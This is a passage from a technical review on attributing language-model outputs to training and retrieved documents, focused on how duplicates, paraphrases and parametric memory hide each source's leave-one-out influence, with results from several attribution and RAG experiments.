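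For the biography and its reprint, one deletion makes the remaining text decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. With n interchangeable copies, each has 1/n, which falls much more slowly than the effect of a copy in random subsets:

| Interchangeable copies | Degree of responsibility of each | Effect of each in random halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
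| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A responsibility of 1/5 also means that the answer will survive the loss of any four copies. Chockler and Halpern similarly suggest that engineers could use a low degree of responsibility for every component as a sign that a system can tolerate failures.

These numbers are not shares of credit, because they don't always add up to 1. They do for interchangeable copies, but they add up to 6 for the six winning voters in the 6–5 election and to 2 for the two passages about the film director. The definition also counts changes regardless of how much each document helped, so a clear biography and a vague history get the same score if either can produce the answer.

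The score also depends on which hypothetical situations we allow. In the search example, the biography has a responsibility of 1 if we allow a situation where the biography is removed and the history stays out of the prompt. If we reject that situation as unrealistic, because the search system would have returned the history, we must also delete the history from the index, and the biography's responsibility falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity for Suzy's throw.

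In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose another graded score that also handles uncertain outcomes. They average over many choices of which facts to hold fixed, whereas under Halpern's 2015 definition one choice that reveals a dependence is enough. They acknowledge that choices revealing no dependence can swamp a rare one that does. Random subsets have the same weakness when there are five copies. Exact searches avoid it but are practical only for small problems. For example, Woydt and colleagues' method, which lists every cause under the 2015 definition, is feasible for models with up to 15 variables.

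### What a zero means

A leave-one-out effect of zero, if measured correctly, means that the document was not necessary for the answer, but the fact or its source may still have played a part. The Curie biography can score zero because a reprint contains the same information, while an article on radium that never mentions her can score zero because it is irrelevant. Deleting the reprint first distinguishes the two, because the biography's effect then rises to 1 while the article's stays at 0.

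The same distinction matters when judging a method that estimates influence. A datamodel can give two interchangeable texts weights of 0.5 each. These weights are wrong as estimates of the texts' leave-one-out effects, but they could still be a sensible way to split a payment between the publishers.

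## What duplicates do to attribution in training data

Training data contains many duplicates, even after developers try to remove them. These duplicates lower the measured influence of each document and make it harder for attribution methods to find the documents that state a fact.

### How common copies are

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) searched four standard text collections for duplicates in two ways. One search found passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word more than once. The other compared whole documents and counted two as near-duplicates if changing fewer than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other.

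| Collection | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |

Some duplicates had already been removed from C4 and RealNews, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still appeared 61,036 times in C4. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933.

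Removing exact duplicates often leaves near-duplicates behind. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that almost 30% of repeated passages in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte dataset, also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed.

The same researchers later studied SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed near-duplicate documents, cutting about half of the original text. Passages can still repeat across documents that differ overall, and more than 700,000 appeared at least 1,000 times. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, picked 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the collection for near-duplicates. Scaled up to the whole collection, their counts imply that each passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within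 50. When they simulated a stricter clean-up that deletes any text sharing 50 consecutive tokens with the passage, about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits remained. These figures describe heavily repeated passages, so typical text probably has far fewer near-duplicates.

All these searches count repeated wording, not repeated facts. Many of the near-duplicates in C4 are pages generated from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. In SlimPajama, Shilov and colleagues found Wikipedia articles on French communes that share a template but describe different places. Two such articles are near-duplicates, but neither can replace the other as a source for a commune's name.

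The searches also miss restatements. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) looks for these by counting documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. Questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA often had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions; 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a question with 300 matching documents would have about 100 that establish the answer, though less popular facts may have only one source.

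### How much a near-duplicate is worth

Shilov and colleagues measured how well a near-duplicate can stand in for an exact copy when a model learns the wording of a passage. They generated passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to add it, along with several altered versions, to further training data for a small model. They then tested how well the model's probabilities distinguished the passages it had seen from those it had not. Finally, they repeated the training with exact copies to find how many produced the same result. This gave the value of one altered version, measured in exact copies. For GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values included:

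| Altered version | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Three other models of similar size gave similar results for replaced tokens. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token sequences with the original were worth the most, which suggests that the model learned from the shared words rather than the shared meaning. A paraphrase was worth no more than a copy of the original with a fifth of its tokens replaced at random.

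These results support the earlier suggestion that a restatement hides less of a document's influence on the document's own wording. The experiment did not test influence on factual answers.

### Less self-influence but more memorization

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how near-duplicates affect self-influence. Its training set had 1,500 records, each a question with its answer. Of these, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five. Each group had one original record and four near-duplicates that differed from it by one random token in the answer.

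They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records, and applied the random-subset estimator to every pair of records. They measured influence using the loss, with the sign chosen so that a positive influence means training on one record improves predictions of the other. They also put each question to a model trained on all the records and compared its answer with the original using BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

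| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the original answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but the model reproduced their answers much more closely. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated almost all of a training answer that had near-duplicates, including the rejected names "Pacific sea bass" and "South American sea bass", but gave the wrong inventor and date. For a unique record about the retirement of the American football player Brett Favre, its answer used little of the original wording. Using self-influence to find memorized text would therefore wrongly rank the unique records above those with near-duplicates.

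The near-duplicates only partly substituted for the original. If any one version had been enough to teach the whole record, the original would have mattered only in the one model in 16 that lacked all four near-duplicates, and self-influence would have fallen to about 0.09. It was actually 0.495, which suggests that each extra version still helped, but less than the one before. In a model trained on all 1,500 records, the leave-one-out effect is probably below 0.495, because all four near-duplicates are present instead of an average of two.

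The exact duplicates that Banaei and colleagues inserted did not mask each other's influence in this way, probably because their model learned much less from each copy and still had much to learn from the next. Meeus and colleagues trained on a small set of records for three epochs, and a single record had a much larger effect than in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. Copies seem to mask each other's influence once the model has learned most of what they contain.

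The last row of the table gives a possible warning sign of near-duplicates. For a unique record, the largest influence was usually its own, about nine times the second-largest. In a group of near-duplicates, the second-largest influence was more than three quarters of the largest. In the plotted example, the five largest influences came from the five versions of the record. A ratio of second-largest to largest influence close to 1 therefore suggests that a document shares its influence with a near-duplicate.

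To check this on real data, Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers using a pool of 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were clearly near-duplicates, and the images with the next five lowest ratios also had obvious near-duplicates. Six examples do not show how many near-duplicates the ratio misses or how often it gives a false alarm. Finding near-duplicates this way also takes more computation than text or image matching, which requires no retraining.

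A low ratio does not show how much the whole group matters. The 1,000 language models could have provided an estimate of that, because about 31 of them would have lacked all five versions of any given record.

### Many documents for one invented fact

The records in a group had almost identical wording. Yu and colleagues studied restatements with a benchmark called CATT, which varies the number of differently worded documents that teach each invented fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fact:

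- An invented function always returns the same invented value. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests.
- A rule sends items to one of two queues. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and other luggage goes to the Cedar queue.

The main experiments used 50 facts of one kind, with up to 50 documents per fact. The test questions used a format that did not appear in any of these documents.

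Each attribution method ranked all the documents by their influence on an answer. If N documents taught the fact, the method's recall was the share of them that appeared in its top N. A random ranking would score about 0.02. On the function task, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. The other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. On the rule task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a text-search formula, did well throughout because the documents and questions shared distinctive words, such as function names.

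Yu and colleagues also added distractors to the function task. Each distractor was a single line in the same format as the test questions, about a different function that returned the same value. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero no matter how many documents conveyed each fact, and EK-FAC's recall also fell.

Models with more documents per fact also saw each document fewer times. The researchers kept the amount of training roughly constant, so a model with one document per fact went through each document 200 times, while a model with 50 went through each only four times. This may be part of the reason recall fell.

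### Finding the tokens that state the fact

Yu and colleagues trace the low recall to two problems. One is dilution, which occurs because a document's score is an average over all its tokens, but only a few of them state the fact. Suppose three of a document's 240 tokens state the fact and score 5 each, while the rest have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The three tokens add 15 to the total, but the random scores give the total a standard deviation of about 15, so many irrelevant documents would rank higher. Averaging only the top three tokens would give this document a score of about 5 and an irrelevant one about 2.5.

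The other problem is the ordinary loss. Its gradient includes a factor of 1 − p, so tokens that the model predicts confidently get little weight. After fine-tuning, these often include the tokens that state the fact.

The training schedule suggests why this might get worse with more documents. A model that has seen one document 200 times is probably confident about nearly all of its tokens, so the factor shrinks all of them by similar amounts. With 50 documents, the model has seen each one only four times but the answer 200 times. If it gives an ordinary word in one of them a probability of 0.5 and the answer 0.99, for example, the word gets 50 times as much weight as the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

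The repair has two parts. It replaces the gradient of the ordinary loss with that of the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p, and it averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The two work much better together. This table shows the recall of the gradient dot product on the function task, for a model trained with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

| Loss for the documents | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
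|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across all the settings, the full repair raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the gradient dot product. The rule task remained harder. In one of its documents, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to item names, while the negative log-odds gave higher scores to the words that matched the answer. Switching to the negative log-odds alone moved the document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

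The best number of tokens to keep differed between the tasks. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows which documents are correct, so this number is hard to choose well.

Yu and colleagues also tested the repair on FTRACE-TREX, an older fact-tracing benchmark, by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. These were the drops in factual accuracy for the largest removals:

| Method | Original scores | Repaired scores |
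|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient dot product | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK used only the new loss, because it has no scores for individual tokens. For the other methods, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points, so most of the improvement came from the loss. This improvement is stronger evidence than recall, because it shows that the repaired scores can be used to find groups of documents that the model's answers depend on.

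### Supporting documents that were not necessary

CATT counts every document that teaches a fact as a correct result, although each one may have almost no leave-one-out effect. In the function task without distractors, models trained with 5, 10, 30 or 50 documents per fact all answered every test question correctly. Removing one document out of 50 would therefore be very unlikely to change an answer, though it might slightly change the answer's probability. A method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly could give all 50 documents scores near zero. If some unrelated documents had slightly larger effects, the method's recall would be low even though its estimates were right.

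Low recall in CATT therefore shows that a method is bad at finding the documents that state a fact, but not that it misidentifies which documents were necessary.

The repair also moves the scores away from the leave-one-out effect. The influence function uses the gradient of the training loss to estimate the effect of removing a document. The factor of 1 − p belongs in that gradient because further training on a token that the model already predicts confidently barely changes the parameters. Removing the factor gives a document more weight for stating a fact, even if the model would have learned the fact from other documents. This is useful for finding all the sources of a claim but would be misleading in a test of whether one source was necessary.

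The rule task shows that a document can also state a fact without being enough to teach it. With one document per rule, models were right only 55% of the time (guessing would give 50%), even after seeing the document 200 times. Accuracy rose to 69% with three documents per rule and 96% with 50. The documents for a rule all listed the same eight examples and differed mainly in how they worded the rule and ordered the examples. This variety apparently helped the model learn a rule it could apply to new items. A restatement in a prompt can replace the original if the model can read the answer from either, but in training the model may need several restatements to learn the fact at all.

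### Removing every relevant document

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether answers depend on whole groups of documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and sorted TriviaQA questions by how many C4 documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. They sampled 100 questions from each range (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all such documents for these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30% of C4.

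The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would probably look very different, as in the earlier calculation with copies.

The deletions were imprecise. About 40% of the documents the researchers checked by hand contained nothing relevant to the question, and the search would have missed any document that called Dante only "the poet". The second model also trained on less text, which made it slightly worse overall. A third model trained without a random 30% of C4 would have shown how much this mattered. The effect was probably small, since Kandpal and colleagues note that even five times as much data usually improves accuracy only a little. The smaller training set is also unlikely to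 explain why accuracy fell mostly on questions with many relevant documents.

### Text that models complete after its removal

Removing a group works only if the group includes all the copies. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed how easily a search for matching text can miss some. Their experiment had four steps:

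1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and record the cases where it produces the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences.
3. Delete every exact match of these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeat the test.

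The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word, and results were similar across model sizes. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. In many of these cases, a researcher who had removed only exact duplicates would have concluded that the output did not depend on the deleted text, even though a slightly altered version was still in the training data.

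Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while training a version of OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them appeared in exactly that form in its training data. The share probably depends heavily on the choice of test sequences, so the difference between 40% and 74.4% may not mean much.

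A stricter filter removes more near-duplicates. When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Many of those were patterns a model could continue without having seen that sequence, such as counting in Roman numerals. But five tokens can be a common phrase, so this filter must also have deleted a lot of unrelated text, which makes its effect harder to attribute to removing the copies alone.

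A model can learn to reproduce a passage even when no single document contains a long piece of it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent passages of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, replacing a different set of tokens with random ones in each version. Even with half of the tokens replaced, a model with only 500 million parameters learned to complete one of the original passages exactly after fine-tuning on these versions. Together the versions contained the whole passage, so removing any one of them would probably have had no noticeable effect. A search for long exact matches would have found none of them.

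## What copies do to attribution among retrieved documents

A search system picks passages that match the same question, so they often repeat one another. Randl and colleagues call it unrealistic to treat the documents retrieved for one query as independent. Researchers study the effects of this overlap by adding, hiding or deleting copies in a prompt and asking the model the question again.

### How often a fact appears more than once

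Yuan and colleagues counted copies in two benchmarks of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. For each question, they listed the facts needed for the answer, such as a company's net income in 2015, and searched for every place that establishes each fact on its own. A benchmark usually marks only one or a few of these places as the correct, or "gold", source. Any other place that establishes the fact is a copy, strict or loose. A pointer such as "see page 16" does not count.

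In MMLongBench-Doc, which asks about long PDFs, 19.5% of 154 test questions (95% CI 14–26%) had a strict copy outside the gold source. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses its citations from 15 retrieved passages and images, 28.1% of 196 questions (95% CI 22–35%) had a candidate outside the gold source that supplied a required fact by itself.

Copies were most common in documents that summarize themselves. They affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, but only 1 of 24 about tutorials. In about half of the MMLongBench-Doc test questions with copies, a copy took a different form from the gold source, typically a sentence restating a chart or table. A search for repeated wording would miss many of these copies.

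The true rates are probably higher. The AI model Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They confirmed nearly all of the copies but found copies in 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for this raises the rates to 30–33% and 34–36%, although 15 questions are a weak basis for a correction. An earlier sample of 54 questions, which the researchers used to work out their rules, had a rate of 43%, and they could not fully explain the difference.

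### Valid sources that count as errors

Benchmarks that accept only the gold source penalize systems for finding a copy. Yuan and colleagues tested four search methods on 46 questions whose gold source had a copy on another page. When they counted copies as correct, the share of questions with a correct top-ranked page rose by 13 to 24 percentage points.

They also rescored the citations of 91 published systems on MMDocRAG. About 11% of the citations the benchmark had marked wrong pointed to strict copies. The original score also favoured systems that cite every copy of a fact over systems that cite one sufficient source. With credit for copies, GPT-4.1-mini, which cited about five sources per question, fell from 10th to 21st. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task, which cited about two, rose from 20th to 4th. The top system stayed the same.

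These scores measure whether a cited source supports the answer. The researchers had to hide the source to find out whether the answer depended on it.

### Hiding one source or all of them

The masking experiment used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls, facts whose key wording appeared only in the gold source. Each prompt contained six pages, including the gold page and, for facts with copies, at least one page with a copy. Yuan and colleagues first asked each question with nothing hidden and kept the correct answers. They then asked again with gray boxes over the gold source, and again with boxes over every instance of the fact they had located. For the one model that read only text, they replaced the hidden lines with a placeholder.

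The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Correct with gold source hidden | Correct with all instances hidden | Lost only when all were hidden | Controls correct with gold source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
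| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

In a leave-one-out test, the gold source would therefore appear unnecessary for 41–56% of the answers, even though those answers depended on the fact. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the correct figure of 92 with the gold source hidden, but answered 72 with every instance of the fact hidden. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain these changes.

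Some answers stayed the same even when all the known instances were hidden. The researchers read the nine cases for Qwen2.5-VL and found that most had an obvious cause, such as a value still visible in a picture or logo.

The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL's 55% runs from 37% to 75%. The researchers also selected the facts and ensured a copy was always present, so the 41–56% range does not measure how often single removals mislead in ordinary use. In MMDocRAG, 24% of the candidate lists contained both a gold source and a copy of the same fact. If the masking results carried over, a single removal would mislead for very roughly one correct answer in eight.

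Two models also failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance, so by their own rule the method is not validated for those models. The check required that, among controls a model could not answer without the document, at most 20% survive hiding the gold source. InternVL3 (20.4%) narrowly failed and GPT-6.1 (28.4%) clearly failed, while Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and the text-only model (11.6%) passed.

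The reason for the failures is reassuring, though. In 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving controls and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19, the fact was still in the prompt, often in a copy that the text search had missed. An answer that relies on a missed copy tends to survive both kinds of masking, which makes the measured effect too small. The two models that passed still provide the stronger evidence.

### Consequences for methods that use single removals

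Some methods act on the result of a single removal. EVICT, for example, hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold source, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16% for controls. But only 18% of the regions it actually cited overlapped any instance of the fact, so Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems.

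DocAttriBench, a benchmark for source attribution, hides each part of a page in turn and marks the part whose removal most reduces the model's confidence in the answer. It then filters out ambiguous cases. Of the questions the researchers annotated, this filter kept 78 of the 115 without copies but only 11 of the 30 with copies. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark partly because it contains few of the questions on which single removals fail.

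ContextCite removes random subsets of sources instead of single sources, but copies affected it too. The researchers ran it on the text-only model with 128 subsets per answer. When a fact had a copy, its gold source received about a third of the score of a control's gold source, and the average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All instances of the fact together received about as much as a control's single gold source. ContextCite therefore detected the answer's dependence on the fact but split the credit among the instances, so a user who looked at only the top few sources could easily miss it. The results cover only 24 answers with copies, and individual rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 subsets.

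### Adding a duplicate

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) instead added copies to ordinary prompts. They gave Qwen3 8B five retrieved passages for each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question they chose one passage, preferably one that the model's output listed as used and the benchmark listed as support. They then deleted it, replaced it with an unhelpful passage, or added a duplicate of it.

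| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Passage deleted | 28.5% |
| Passage replaced | 27.0% |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5% |

The last row also works as a leave-one-out test on a prompt with two copies, because deleting the duplicate restores the original prompt. That deletion changes accuracy by zero percentage points, with a 95% interval of ±2.5 points. Deleting both copies lowers accuracy by 30 points. The same passage therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 30 points without a duplicate and about zero with one. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern on 100 questions, answering 69% correctly with the original prompt, 48% after deletion and 67% after duplication.

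The duplicate did have a small effect. Besides answering, the model listed the passages it had used and gave its confidence, and Jain and Vedam combined changes in all three into a score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.07 for duplication and 0.63 for deletion. The effect appeared wherever they placed the duplicate, but it was smaller at the end of the prompt. A duplicate can therefore change which sources a model reports without making its answers more accurate.

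Passages can also substitute for each other without being copies. For 51 questions, the search had returned at least two supporting passages. Deleting one passage lowered the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.21 or 0.19, depending on which was deleted. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49. The joint effect is about 0.10 larger than the sum of the single effects, which indicates partial substitution under the two-document formula given earlier. For seven of the questions, neither deletion mattered alone, but deleting both passages made the answer wrong.

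### Duplicates, paraphrases and different genres

The HotpotQA questions concern real facts, some of which the model had already learned in training. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* by using documents about invented events. Each of their 1,900 questions had documents in five genres (news, social media, corporate text, encyclopedia articles and blogs), and GPT-4o could answer the question from any one of them. They gave four smaller models up to five documents, which were either exact duplicates of one document, paraphrases of it by another language model, or documents from different genres.

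This table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model | One document | Five duplicates | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Duplicates and paraphrases mostly made no significant difference, with small exceptions. The 1B model gained 3 to 4 points from paraphrases and from two or three duplicates, the 3B model lost 3 points with five duplicates, and the 8B model did slightly worse with two or three paraphrases. Documents from different genres helped every model, and five such documents produced 17–47% more correct answers than five duplicates.

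Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres. They repeated the test with the 8B model on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording, and different genres still raised accuracy, from 41.7% to 64.7%. The gain therefore cannot come only from extra documents that contain the exact answer. But some genres are also much easier for models to use. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 80% with an encyclopedia article alone and 53% with a social media post alone, and a set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia article. The 8B model scored 84.6% with the encyclopedia article alone and 87.8% with all five genres, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions. Much of the gain may come from adding one clear document rather than from variety.

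In either case, documents that add to accuracy can still have small leave-one-out effects. The four-genre prompt is the five-genre prompt without its last document. Deleting that document lowers the 8B model's accuracy only from 87.8% to 86.5%, while deleting all five lowers it to 2.1%.

### Repetition on disputed questions

A paraphrase may matter more when a question is disputed. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. In one experiment on 200 questions, models saw only passages that opposed their initial answer. The passages came either from different web pages or from GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single page.

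Across four models, passages from different pages changed the answer for 63–68% of questions, and paraphrases did so for 70–77%. The gap for any one model could be partly chance, but paraphrases changed more answers in all four. When an answer did change, it took fewer passages from different pages (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). When the prompt already contained one passage for each side, repetition had less effect on Llama-3.1-70B, though not consistently on the smaller models.

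This result and the one for invented facts come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the invented-facts experiment, the model had to find an answer that no other document disputed, and five paraphrases of an unclear document may all be unclear. On a disputed question, a model may treat repetition as a sign of agreement, as Naphade suggests. A paraphrase can then influence the answer without adding a new argument, and deleting one of several could change a close decision. Whether a copy is redundant therefore depends on the question as well as the text.

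### Asking the model which document mattered

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would have the most impact if removed. For 200 questions, he compared its reply with the passage whose removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. They matched 26% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing among about nine passages per question, so the replies were better than chance but usually wrong.

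The paper concludes that a model's own account cannot reveal how useful a document was. This is harder to establish when passages overlap. Suppose three passages report the same strong study and a fourth makes a weaker argument that appears nowhere else:

| Removed | Change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Any one report of the study | 0.01 |
| The weaker argument | 0.02 |
| All three reports | 0.30 |

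The leave-one-out test selects the weaker argument. It would count a model as unfaithful for naming one of the three reports, even though the model's answer depended far more on the study they describe than on that argument.

Llama was asked about removing a single passage, so the 26% is a fair measure of how well it predicted single removals, but a poor one of whether it can identify the evidence its answer depended on. Naphade did not measure overlap or remove similar passages together, so it is unclear how many mismatches come from copies.

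Small effects make the comparison even less reliable. The paper gives the average shift in Llama's probability from all the passages together as 0.0074 in one place and 0.074 in another. With either figure, the effects of removing single passages probably often differed very little, and the passage with the largest effect may have ranked first because of something minor, such as its position in the prompt.

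### Parametric memory as a hidden copy

The model's parametric memory can also hold a copy of the fact. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. Deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, whether or not the model used it.

Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 113 questions that it could answer from memory. When a passage agreed with its memory, the model gave the shared answer 99% of the time. When they edited the passage to support a different answer, the model followed the passage for 64% of the questions and its memory for 31%. A deletion test would have shown the passages to be unnecessary for nearly all of these questions, yet editing them changed most of the answers. The researchers point out that this does not identify the source of the original answer. A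 model that follows a passage when it conflicts with memory may have used memory, the passage or both when they agreed.

The usual check for a hidden copy is a closed-book control, in which the model answers the same question without documents. If the model answers correctly, deleting every retrieved source may change nothing. In the HotpotQA experiment, Qwen3 8B answered 22% of questions correctly without documents and 58% with them. Some of the answers that stayed the same when a passage was deleted therefore probably came from memory.

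The share of questions a model can answer without retrieved documents varies greatly between subjects. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) reports that models answered 16–36% of a set of questions about Mexican regulations without evidence and 97–100% with it. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that on KILT, a benchmark of knowledge-intensive tasks, a model could produce most of its correct answers without retrieved text. A removal experiment on KILT would therefore show little dependence on the documents, even if the model had used them.

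Closed-book controls can misjudge what a model knows in either direction. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) used one on 1,386 questions and classified 1,131 as unknown to the model, but describes this result as a proxy, not proof that the model lacks the knowledge. A passage might help the model recall a fact it cannot produce unaided. Conversely, a correct closed-book answer may be a guess, especially on yes-or-no questions.

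Invented facts avoid most of these problems because no training document contains them. In the experiment with different genres, the four models answered 2–4% of questions correctly without documents, so nearly all of their correct answers depended on the prompt. Another approach, described in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), is to train models on anonymized text so that they learn few facts. On two question sets, these models scored 0.4–3.9% without documents, compared with 11–40% for ordinary models of the same sizes.

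But inventing the facts may change more than the model's ability to recall the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones and kept the structure of the text and questions. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. When the models failed, they rarely gave the original answer from Wikipedia, so familiarity seems to help models reason about a text even when they do not simply recall the answer. So although experiments with invented facts are good for separating the effect of documents from that of memory, the size of a document's effect may differ for real facts.

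### Which copy the model read

Removing copies cannot show which one the model read. In the masking experiment, for example, the text-only model kept 76% of its answers whether only the gold source or only the copies were hidden.

Putting a false value in one copy would make the two distinguishable, but it would also create a conflict that was not in the original prompt. The model might follow the first copy when the copies disagree and combine both when they agree. The same limitation applies to conflicts between a passage and the model's memory.

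Citations do not settle attribution either. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that, when every document in the prompt was relevant, models cited English documents more accurately than documents in other languages. A document's position also affected this preference. A model may thus cite one of several equally good sources because of that source's language or place in the prompt.

A model's internal state can provide evidence that its output cannot. Yu, Xing and colleagues compared this state when a model read an agreeing passage and when it read a conflicting one. The size of the difference predicted whether the model would follow the conflicting passage, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.87 for ContextCite, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used only 112 questions. The method also needs a conflict, so it does not show which of two agreeing sources a model used.

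Van Dort and Heuss examined what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a one-sentence document containing the answer or an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, and measured whether this made the model more likely to begin a citation than to end the sentence.

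Early in its computation, the model linked the name "Uganda" in the document with the same name in the question. Changing the internal values at the name in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation effect. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. The researchers conclude that the model may generate the citation through a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

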